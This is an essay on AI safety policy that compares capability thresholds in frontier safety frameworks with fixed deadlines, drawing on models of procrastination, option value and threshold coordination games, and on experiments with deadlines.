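# Can AI Capability Thresholds Mobilize Institutions the Way Fixed Deadlines Do?

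## Fixed deadlines, capability thresholds and what it means to mobilize an institution

In AI policy, a capability threshold is a stated level of ability that calls for a stated response once an AI model reaches it. A fixed deadline is a date, publicly known in advance, by which somebody must have finished something. Both are meant to get institutions to address a danger before it does harm. Deadlines have the longer record. Programmers in many countries, for example, worked to a fixed deadline when they repaired computer systems before 1 January 2000. Much of AI safety policy now relies on thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which link what a company's models can do to the safeguards it will apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier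 AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve included capability thresholds. Nobody has yet settled whether a threshold can bring about the early, joint effort that a deadline sometimes has.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky considers an AI model that could talk a person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model could give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent, its developer could release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from getting that help. The developer would also have to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely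 to obtain them. A dated rule against the same danger would instead require every developer to have the same protections by, say, the end of 2027, whatever its models could do by then.

Fixed deadlines and capability thresholds both leave some uncertainty about AI progress. People working to a deadline know when they must finish but not how dangerous models will be by then, while people working to a threshold know what protection a dangerous model must have but not when they will need it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, describes a similar trade-off between capping the monthly risk of catastrophe and capping how many months late a new capability may arrive: "each rule fixes one outcome and lets another bear the uncertainty." Gan's deadline limits delay and is not a due date for safeguards.

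### The parts of an if-then commitment

An "if-then" commitment is a rule of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place." The name comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which urged AI companies to lay out such commitments while governments worked on regulation. A full commitment has a trigger capability, a test for it, a required safeguard and a promise to delay if the safeguard is missing. Many designs add an escape clause.

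The choice of trigger affects mobilization. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests that a trigger capability should be part of a plausible route to very large harm, such as a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, and that the safeguard should be hard to build. If a quick, cheap measure would address a risk, Karnofsky sees no clear need for an if-then commitment, because developers can take the measure as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. If-then commitments are meant for safeguards that need long preparation and perhaps new inventions.

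Testing for the trigger is harder than describing it. The decisive experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can set safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, and most tests in use in 2024 were question sets far easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Once a model passes those, its developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

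Because tests are imprecise, a commitment can include a buffer, so the duty begins when a model comes near the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Because that margin is measured in compute, the number of months it gives people to build safeguards depends on how fast the company scales up.

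The promise to delay makes the rest of the commitment binding, because without it a developer could reach the threshold, note the missing safeguard and carry on. In the weapons example, a developer without the protections may not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause further development once warning signs appeared.

The escape clause weakens the commitment to pause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) would let a developer continue scaling in some scenarios if it believes that other companies' scaling poses unacceptable risks and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. The clause protects a careful developer from simply losing to a careless one, but it also makes each company's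 duty depend on its own judgment of its rivals.

### Why the designers preferred a condition

The plainest argument for capability thresholds is cost. A developer whose models lack the trigger capability pays for little beyond tests, while a fixed date or an immediate pause would burden everyone, including developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

The political argument probably mattered more. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can sign an if-then commitment because they expect it to bring real safeguards in the near future, and people who expect them much later, or never, can sign because they see it as a promise to run some evaluations. METR had both groups in mind in 2023, though it also expected voluntary commitments to fall short and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. Bengio and colleagues similarly argued that legal requirements could win support despite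 disagreement about timelines if they took effect automatically at capability milestones and relaxed when progress slowed. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) find such commitments attractive because they fix who acts and how "without needing to predict when."

*We're Not Ready* (2023) says that Karnofsky would choose a global pause, backed by regulation, if everyone shared the same view of the risks. Because people disagreed, Karnofsky thought that advocating an immediate pause might well produce only a partial one, which might leave out some countries or ban large training runs while leaving other routes to progress open. Wide agreement that *some* conditions would justify a pause seemed more achievable. (The essay discloses Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president and a resulting financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.)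 One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause, in which case Karnofsky's compromise conceded more than necessary.

The main difficulty with thresholds may be that people have to estimate when a threshold will be reached in order to prepare for it. Karnofsky suggested in the same essay that adequate information security could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for the science of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People have to begin work of that length long before any model reaches the trigger, so they have to assume a date even if they adopted the if-then commitment without agreeing on one. The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts this, and describes a company that forecasts dangerous capabilities "in N years" and staffs its safety teams to be ready by then.

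### What a date supplies and a threshold may not

Several features could explain why a fixed deadline gets work done:

- Everyone affected knows the date.
- Everyone knows that the others know it, so a firm that spends early can expect its suppliers and competitors to be spending too.
- Planners can count back from it and give each task its own start date.
- People notice when it passes with the work unfinished.
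- The party under the duty cannot move it.

Not every date has all of these. A legislature can postpone a deadline it set, unlike the arrival of the year 2000, and a deadline that people expect to be postponed is a poor basis for planning.

A company can publish a threshold, but outsiders may not learn that a model has crossed it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes a crossing difficult for third parties to verify. This can also hide a company's failure to do what it committed to do at the threshold. Anyone can ask whether the work is complete once a deadline has passed, but with a threshold somebody must first establish that a model has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement on this point can block coordinated action. Developers sometimes act without settling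 the question, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several that applied stronger safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, some because they could not rule out a crossing. The report also notes that no standardized external audits exist to check whether companies keep to their frameworks.

Shared measurement could make it easier to see when thresholds are crossed or missed. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies and a single measurement procedure that auditors could check. When they tried to derive such minimums, they could build a workable model for cyberattacks, though with very uncertain numbers, and they could base a threshold for automated AI research on the observed rate of AI progress. They found too little evidence to defend any figure for biological weapons, even though these are so often the standard example of a threshold.

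Institutions can also supply knowledge of what others intend. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file time-stamped if-then plans in a standard form. Each plan would list triggers, actions and the resources behind them. Parties might also post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their trigger arrived. Such a registry would help the parties know one another's plans, but they would still not know when they would have to carry them out.

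Of a deadline's features, a threshold most clearly lacks a date to count back from, and the available additions only approximate one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led AI project require staff to report a capability at a level well below the one that would bring a pause, which would provide some warning. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, would build in lead time more directly. It would set the threshold at a point from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need some minimum length of time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. But whoever set the threshold would have to estimate the speed of future progress, which the if-then form otherwise lets people avoid.

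The hardest feature of a true deadline to reproduce is that the party it binds cannot move it. Under a voluntary policy, the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for their own revision. Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic, which had listed cyberattack capabilities in its policy without settling on a threshold for them, dropped the category in February 2026 but continued to test for it. Regulators could write the thresholds instead, but *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from international bank regulation, notes that fixed thresholds invite strategic behavior around them. It recommends thresholds that adjust to the pace of AI progress. Companies would find an adjustable threshold harder to game, but also harder to prepare for.

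A threshold does have one important advantage over a fixed deadline: it takes effect when dangerous capabilities arrive, provided that the tests work. If those capabilities arrive a year before a deadline, every party can be on schedule and still unprotected. If they arrive ten years after it, the parties have spent the money early and perhaps on the wrong safeguards. A developer that is behind on its safeguards can also postpone crossing a threshold by slowing its own research, which would not delay a fixed deadline.

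### How to tell whether an institution has mobilized

Mobilization means moving money, staff and authority to a task early enough, and across enough parties, to finish it in time. Publishing a policy may be a step toward mobilization, but it is not enough. The ways to check for mobilization differ somewhat between a single organization and a group.

| What to check | Inside one organization | Among many |
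|---|---|---|
| Resources | Budget, staff and decision-making authority went to the safeguard | Each party whose help is necessary committed its share |
| Start date | Work began at least one lead time before the crossing | The party with the longest lead time also began early enough |
| Parties acting | The relevant teams are at work | Enough developers, agencies and infrastructure operators are at work |
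| Completion | The safeguard works before a model needs it | No gap remains at a developer or agency that others depend on |

The date by which work on a safeguard must start is easy to overlook. If a model crosses the threshold on date *T* and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, work must begin by *T* − *L*. If work begins only on a warning that comes *w* months before *T*, and *w* is shorter than *L*, the safeguard will be *L* − *w* months late. For example, if strong security takes eighteen months to build and the warning comes six months ahead, the developer must either pause for twelve months or go on without the protection. Starting late doesn't compromise safety if the developer really would pause, but it does if the developer expects to use its escape clause.

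Bengio and colleagues set a demanding standard for resources, calling on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. The early evidence from companies is limited. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. This suggests that a threshold can lead one organization to hire more staff, but it is the company's own account and gives no figures.

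A chief executive can turn a threshold into a date by choosing a forecast and setting each team's deadlines, but nobody has that authority over a dozen rival companies and several governments. Mengesha finds that company policies are strong at controlling decisions within a single organization and weak at helping many organizations adapt together. Each company that slows down or invests in standby capacity bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind expects its own framework to reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

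Governments also need lead time. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before AI crosses a capability threshold. In a pilot study, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a range of AI crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not field the capability in time without specific preparation. The research team produced the ratings, with at most two ratings for each capability, so they are best treated as preliminary. In some scenarios involving loss of control over an AI system, the team judged as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, which would mean that lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

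## What theory predicts when a date or a threshold is uncertain

A capability threshold has no set date to plan back from, so those responsible for a safeguard can tell themselves in any month that the next month will do just as well, and they will usually be right. Economists have modeled this situation in several ways, and not all of their models predict that deadlines work better.

### Present bias and the missing last period

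O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would pick the seven hours. On 1 April itself, most people would be inclined to put the work off. This is present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, compared with all later ones. In the "quasi-hyperbolic" model of present bias, a person at time *t* values the present and the future as

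*u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …)

where *u* is well-being in each period. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience, which builds up steadily with distance in time. The factor β (beta) applies equally to everything that is not happening now. If β is 1, the person ranks two dates the same way no matter when the question comes up. If β is below 1, the ranking can flip as the earlier date arrives.

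Suppose a manager can pay 10 now for a safeguard that will bring benefits of 100 later. The manager gives all later outcomes half weight (β = 0.5) and doesn't discount them further (δ = 1). In each period there is a chance *h* that time runs out before the next one, which would make the safeguard useless. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Acting next period is worth 0.5 × (1 − *h*) × (100 − 10), or 45(1 − *h*), because the cost would then also be in the future and get half weight. A manager who expects to act next period therefore waits whenever *h* is below 1/9, or about 11 percent.

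The calculation is the same in the next period, so the manager waits again. If *h* is 5 percent, time will more likely than not have run out after fourteen periods of waiting. Without present bias, acting now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 90(1 − *h*), so the manager acts at once for any *h* above zero.

If the last period is known, the biased manager acts in it, because the choice is then between 40 and nothing. By waiting, the manager may still give up more than necessary. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report in the first week. A person with a β of 0.5 who does not foresee the later delays puts it off until the fourth week and misses the best film. A person with the same bias who foresees them writes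 it in the second week.

Foresight can therefore partly substitute for a date. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, studied tasks with no last period and found that people who fully understand their own bias delay only briefly. If *h* is 5 percent, the manager above would accept a delay of two periods, which is worth 40.6, but not one of three, which is worth 38.6. A manager who realizes that waiting today would mean waiting three periods will act today. But a fairly small misjudgment can undo this. If the manager expects to give later outcomes a weight of 0.6 from next period on, when the true weight will still be 0.5, each delay seems likely to last two periods at most, and the manager never acts.

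According to the same paper, people plan more ambitious and demanding tasks when more is at stake, which may make them more likely to put those tasks off. Karnofsky would reserve if-then commitments for safeguards that are hard to build, which are this kind of task.

Costs can also change while people wait. *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) models a task whose cost fluctuates at random. In the limiting case where "now" lasts only an instant, people who do not foresee their own bias never finish without a deadline unless the cost falls to zero. With a deadline, they wait until the last moment and then act only if the cost is not too high. The manager in the example would let even the last period pass if the cost had risen above 50.

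A capability threshold has no last period, but it may still prompt action if people can see it approaching. As test results climb toward the threshold, *h* rises, and the manager acts once *h* passes 1/9. A sudden jump in capability would not prompt the manager to act beforehand.

### What lead time changes

So far, the safeguard has worked as soon as the manager paid for it. Suppose instead that it takes five periods to build and that *h* is 12 percent, just high enough for the manager to buy an instant safeguard. The chance of finishing before time runs out is then only 53 percent. Starting now is worth about 16 and starting next period about 19, so the manager waits. A manager without present bias would still start at once. Lead time makes an early start more important, but it also makes a biased manager less willing to start early, because the reward for paying now is less certain.

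A known date does not help people who start at the last minute either. If a safeguard takes five periods to complete and is due at the end of period 20, work must start at the beginning of period 16. A manager who waits until period 20 to start will finish four periods late. A manager who knows the lead time can treat period 16 as the deadline for starting, but this leaves no slack, so the safeguard will be two periods late if the work takes seven periods. Outsiders would notice a missed due date but probably not a missed start date, because nothing goes wrong when the start date passes.

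Long projects also give people several chances to stop. *The value of information on deadlines* (Serena, 2018) cites earlier work by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which procrastinators put in the effort for the first stage of a two-stage project and then never finish the project. This is a reason to give each stage its own date. *Incentives for Procrastinators*, also by O'Donoghue and Rabin, finds that if the person setting the incentives does not know how burdensome the task is for the procrastinator, the best scheme typically punishes delay more heavily as time passes.

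However, not knowing the deadline sometimes increases effort. Serena's model compares workers who know whether they have one period or two with workers who do not. When the reward for finishing is fairly high, uncertainty can make completion more likely. For example, if early work does the most good, workers who fear a short deadline work in the first period, when they might otherwise have made less effort. With a lower reward, workers who know the deadline do better. If workers procrastinate strongly enough, uncertainty has no advantage at any reward. So an unknown crossing date might motivate a well-run developer that has a lot to lose, but it is a poor way to motivate an organization that already tends to put things off.

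This may not apply to institutions, which have no impulses of their own. The model fits only if the people in charge weigh the present heavily, perhaps because they expect to leave before the benefits arrive. But as O'Donoghue and Rabin note, Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later ones, which is somewhat like a succession of chief executives or governments. A rush of work just before a deadline does not prove present bias, either. Fischer shows in *Read This Paper Later* that ordinary impatience can produce one, though only at an extremely high discount rate.

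### When waiting is rational

The same delay can be sensible. Suppose the manager has no present bias but sees only a 50 percent chance that anyone will need the safeguard, and will know for certain next period. Building now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Waiting, and then building only if there is a need, is worth 0.5 × (1 − *h*) × 90 = 45(1 − *h*). The biased manager's figures are the same, so an outside observer could not tell the two apart in the first period. In the second period, the unbiased manager has the information and either builds the safeguard or drops it, while the biased manager faces the same choice as before. An institution's behavior after it gets the evidence it was waiting for is therefore more informative than the delay itself.

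Economists call the value of keeping a decision open *option value*. In an example from lecture slides by Zhao, an investment costs $84 and will return either $5 or $15 a year indefinitely, with equal chances. At a 10 percent interest rate, investing now is worth $16 on average. Waiting a year to learn the return, and investing only if it is $15, is worth $30. Waiting has this value only if the payoff is uncertain, the investor can delay, the delay brings information, and the investment is hard to undo. Some AI safeguards meet these conditions better than others. A developer cannot easily recover the cost of a specialized secure data center, but it can reassign a team that writes dangerous-capability tests.

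Option value can even justify a trigger in place of a date. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) asks when a government should adopt a permanent policy against a pollutant whose future harm is uncertain. The best rule is to adopt the policy once the harm per unit of pollution reaches a critical level. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets that level where the policy's expected benefits equal its costs. Uncertainty multiplies this level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes more volatile. With a 4 percent discount rate, 20 percent annual volatility and no upward trend in the harm, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm per unit is twice the level ordinary analysis would require.

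But damage can be irreversible too, which favors acting early. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, notes that the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on timing and offers no general formula for which effect is larger. An uncertain tipping point, beyond which damage becomes extremely severe, is a reason for earlier and stronger action, but Pindyck leaves open how much earlier or stronger. Building strong security too soon wastes a developer's money, while building it too late may let thieves take its model weights, which it cannot recover.

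The case for waiting is also weaker when preparation is slow. In the basic version of Pindyck's 1998 model, emissions fall as soon as the government adopts the policy. Other economists have added a delay between the decision to invest and the result. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay is short. When the delay is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, and the range of uncertainty that has this effect widens as the delay grows. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that, in the special case where the delay exceeds a certain length and the investor does not discount the future, uncertainty changes neither the best timing nor the best size of the investment. These are models of commercial investment, so they do not settle how an AI developer should behave. Still,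 they suggest that "wait and see" is a better argument for postponing a safeguard that takes a month to prepare than one that takes three years.

Whether a deadline helps depends heavily on why people are delaying. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, people without present bias never choose a shorter deadline for themselves, because extra time always gives them another chance to do the task when it takes less effort. People who know they have this bias sometimes choose one. A government deadline may get developers to act if they are procrastinating, but if they have good reasons to wait, it makes them spend money before they know what to spend it on.

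### Why a group needs to know where the danger lies

A single organization can decide for itself when to start. Among several developers and governments, each has a reason to wait for the others, and the strength of that reason depends on the kind of game they are in. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. In a coordination game, each party wants to contribute as long as it expects the others to. Agreements are much easier to keep in a coordination game because nobody gains by breaking one alone.

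*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) shows that a known danger point can turn the first kind of game into the second. In the model, countries cut emissions at a rising cost, and each cut benefits every country a little. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, each country also suffers a catastrophic loss *X*. When the countries know the threshold and have agreed to meet it exactly, a country that cuts even slightly less than its share causes the catastrophe, so no country wants to fall short if *X* is large enough. Barrett also shows that a treaty can sustain full participation in these conditions. If one country leaves, the others scale back their own cuts until the country that left prefers to make up the difference itself, which costs it more than staying in.

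Uncertainty about the threshold removes most of this incentive. A country that cuts a little less now raises the risk of catastrophe only slightly, and may decide that the saving is worth it. Barrett works through a case with 20 countries in which the threshold is 600 units of total cuts, or could with equal likelihood be anywhere in a range around 600:

| Where the threshold may lie | Smallest loss *X* that justifies eliminating the risk, for all 20 countries together | Smallest loss *X* at which each country will do its share if the others do |
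|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 8,703 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 9,923 |
| 500 to 700 | 113 | 11,560 |
| 450 to 750 | 153 | 13,323 |

A range of only ten units either side of 600 hardly changes what the countries ought to do together. But the loss that would make each country do it willingly is about twenty times as large. For losses between a row's two figures, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma, because all would benefit from avoiding the catastrophe but each has a reason to leave it to the others.

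Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, use a simpler version in which each unit of expensive effort has a fixed price. Let *c* be that price (the paper writes it as *c*B) and let *b* be the benefit that one unit brings its giver apart from any effect on the catastrophe. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between *Q*min and *Q*max. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/(*Q*max − *Q*min). The unit pays for itself, from its giver's point of view, only if

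*X* / (*Q*max − *Q*min) ≥ *c* − *b*

or in words, if the loss divided by the width of the range is at least the net private cost of the unit. The dividing line is therefore a range of width *X*/(*c* − *b*). With a narrower range, each party will do its share if the others do. With a wider one, each party does better by leaving the expensive effort to others.

Suppose ten players each stand to lose €15, and each unit of effort costs the giver €1 and returns €0.05 to every player. The dividing line is then a range 15.8 units wide. If the range is 10 units wide, one more unit of effort reduces the giver's expected loss by €1.50, more than the net cost of €0.95. If the range is 20 units wide, the reduction is only €0.75 and the giver loses money, even though the ten players' combined expected loss falls by €7.50. Laboratory groups playing with these figures behaved much as the model predicts.

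Better knowledge of a threshold may therefore have no effect until the uncertainty is small enough, and then a large one. Cutting the range from 100 units to 20 would leave these players in a prisoners' dilemma, but cutting it from 20 to 10 would get them out. Even then they could fail, because no player can reach the threshold alone. If each expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing remains a stable outcome. The players still need some assurance that the others will act, which a treaty or a public registry of plans might provide.

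Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters far less. If the parties care only about averages, replacing *X* with the expected loss leaves the results unchanged. Barrett gives the example of the Year 2000 computer problem, where people knew the threshold exactly but did not know how bad the consequences would be, whereas AI developers do not know how much harm a model could do, at what level of ability the harm would begin, or how much protection would prevent it.

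Barrett's model treats perhaps a century of decisions as a single period, so it does not directly cover uncertainty about when a danger will arrive, but a similar calculation seems to apply. Suppose each unit of effort makes a group of developers ready one month sooner, and the danger is equally likely to arrive in any month of a given range. One more unit then lowers the chance of being late by one divided by the number of months in the range. Narrowing the range from ten years to one makes that unit ten times as valuable to the developer that supplies it.

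A company or regulator can write an exact threshold into a policy even if nobody knows where the danger begins. But this alone will not have the effect that Barrett describes, because crossing the written threshold does not automatically cause a catastrophe. Barrett jokingly suggests a "Doomsday Machine" that would set off a climate disaster at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. A serious alternative is for people to impose a penalty. Barrett attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to trade restrictions that turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. An exact AI threshold might work similarly if developers that breached it were sure to lose something valuable, such as access to customers or computing power.

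### Promises that their makers can revise

A penalty works only if people expect somebody to impose it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why they may not. They call a policy *consistent* if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and that policymakers will keep choosing in the same way. Such a policy can leave everyone worse off. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood protection there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a government that considers all the future effects of its decisions will give in, because by then it can no longer influence the decision to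 build.

This problem, known as *time inconsistency*, affects dated rules. Suppose a law requires five developers to secure their model weights by the end of 2027. They will prepare if they expect the government to enforce the deadline, and enforcement will then take little effort. But if they expect a postponement, none of them will prepare, and at the end of 2027 the government will have to either shut down all five or move the date. Moving the date may well be the better choice by then, because the developers expected a postponement and did not prepare.

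Thresholds have the same weakness. A company may sincerely promise to pause if its models reach a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready. By the time a model reaches that level, the company has already paid to train it, and rivals may be close behind. Revising the promise can then look like the responsible choice, and a company that wrote its own policy is free to revise it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Rivals, employees and regulators who foresee this will give the promise less weight from the start. A company that interprets its own tests can also leave the promise unchanged and decide that its model has not quite reached the dangerous level.

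A policymaker can be bound in advance and still take new information into account. Kydland and Prescott note in a footnote that planned decisions can depend on later observations. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different actions in different circumstances, and both kinds constrain policymakers in advance. A threshold can therefore keep much of the option value that a fixed date gives up, without leaving the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. For this to work with a slow safeguard, outsiders would have to be able to observe the triggering condition, the condition would have to occur at least the safeguard's lead time before the danger, and someone other than the developer would have to enforce the response.

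## Experiments on deadlines and if-then plans with individuals and teams

In models of present bias, a known deadline can get a procrastinator to act when nothing else does. For more than twenty years, the usual evidence that this works in practice was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002). *Psychological Science* retracted the article on 2 September 2026, and the remaining experiments are much less favorable to deadlines.

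### The retracted study and its replication

In the first of the article's two experiments, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers and lost 1 percent of the grade for each day a paper was late. One section of 48 students had evenly spaced due dates, while the 51 students in the other section set their own. The average grade was about 89 in the section with imposed dates and about 86 in the other. Nobody handed in a paper late.

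In the second experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. In Ariely and Wertenbroch's 2001 working paper, students with one text due each week found 136.1 errors on average and were half a day late in total. Students who set their own dates found 103.5 errors and were 6.5 days late. Those with a single final deadline found 69.6 errors and were 12 days late.

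In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) concluded that somebody had tampered with or fabricated the proofreading data. The supposed effect of deadlines was larger than the difference in height between men and women. In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 students had a "twin" with the same score on each of the three texts. Students who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found that somebody had altered 13 final grades in the course experiment, which made it look as if students who spread out their own deadlines did better than those who did not.

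Wertenbroch, who according to Simonsohn and colleagues never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the article. In an August 2026 statement, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said the surviving records are not enough to resolve them. The altered grades left their section's average unchanged, so they do not explain the three-point gap between the two sections. But that gap comes from only two classes, and Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* that Wertenbroch told the investigators much or all of the data was false.

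*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) had already cast doubt on the result. Hyndman and Bisin gave 124 people much the same proofreading job at double the pay. Evenly spaced deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. People with these deadlines submitted 52 percent of their texts, the highest rate of the three groups, but the differences could have been due to chance. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have detected an effect as large as the original, but it might have missed a modest benefit.

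About nine in ten of the people who could set themselves earlier deadlines did so. Wertenbroch's response to the investigation cites this as evidence that people want deadlines with real downsides, regardless of what the deadlines achieve. An institution's willingness to bind itself is therefore weak evidence that the commitment will work.

All three groups also had the same final date. The replication tested whether dividing one deadline into three helps. It cannot show what happens when there is no final date, as with a capability threshold.

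### Why interim deadlines can backfire

*Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 197 students had two weeks to alphabetize three long lists of words. They earned $15 for each correct list they finished by its deadline. Students with only a final deadline completed 47.0 percent of the lists, those with imposed interim deadlines completed 40.6 percent, and those who could set their own completed 36.8 percent. Only the difference between 47.0 and 36.8 percent is statistically significant.

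The interim deadlines did affect when students worked. Completions jumped just before each one, and by the first two, students with interim deadlines had done at least as well as those without. But the students without interim deadlines kept finishing lists afterward and ended up ahead.

Starting late caused much of the trouble. Students who began a list a few hours before it was due had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing it, compared with at least 70 percent for those who began a week or more ahead. Mistakes were common, and they were hard to find because the software showed that a list contained an error but not where. The students had not expected such difficulty, and on average put their chances of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 percent. Of those who tried the first list and gave up, 92 percent never attempted the second.

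Burger and colleagues (2011), whose experiment Hyndman and Bisin summarize, offered students $95 to log 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60 percent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked. When they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, only about 40 percent succeeded.

In both experiments, people who missed an interim deadline lost money they could not recover, and in the second they lost the whole payment. Interim dates probably work better if they leave time to correct mistakes and if a team that misses one still has a reason to continue. This matters for AI safeguards that nobody has built before, because planners are likely to misjudge the difficulty.

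*The Timing of Suboptimality* reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to comparing a fixed deadline with a threshold. Participants divided their time between a task with immediate rewards and one with delayed rewards. They came close to the mathematically best strategy when they knew how long they had, but when the deadline was uncertain, they spent too much time on the immediate rewards early on and tried to catch up too late. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of planning over so many possible end dates rather than weak motivation. If so, even a conscientious organization might start too late on a safeguard with an unknown due date. However, the participants were individuals doing an artificial task, and an organization can use forecasts and planning tools to make the calculation easier.

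### How long a window people should have

Several experiments have compared short deadlines with long ones for small tasks that people can finish in one sitting. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to return a lengthy questionnaire. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, handed out café vouchers. Taubinsky (2014) invited people to take an online survey. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders and promised $10 to charity for each five-minute survey they completed.

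| Task | Completed with a short window | Completed with a long window | Completed with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid questionnaire (Tversky and Shafir) | 60% (5 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |
| Café voucher (Shu and Gneezy) | 31% (3 weeks) | 6% (2 months) | Not tested |
| Online survey (Taubinsky) | 59% (2 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | Not tested |
| Survey for charity (Knowles and colleagues) | 6.6% (1 week) | 5.5% (1 month) | 8.3% |

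The voucher results show that people also put off pleasant things. Shu and Gneezy asked people to predict their own behavior, and those considering the longer window thought they were more likely to use the voucher. A long window seems generous, and each day in it seems as good as any other to visit the café.

Forgetting explains part of the pattern. In Taubinsky's experiment, a reminder raised completion by 31 percentage points among people with three weeks, but by only 15 points among people with two days. Organizations have less reason to forget, because they can pay someone to keep track of a task. A longer window does not always reduce completion. Damgaard and Gravert (2017) asked past donors to a Danish charity for money and offered to match gifts made by a deadline. The windows ranged from a few days to 34 days, but their length made no difference because people tended to give promptly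 or not at all.

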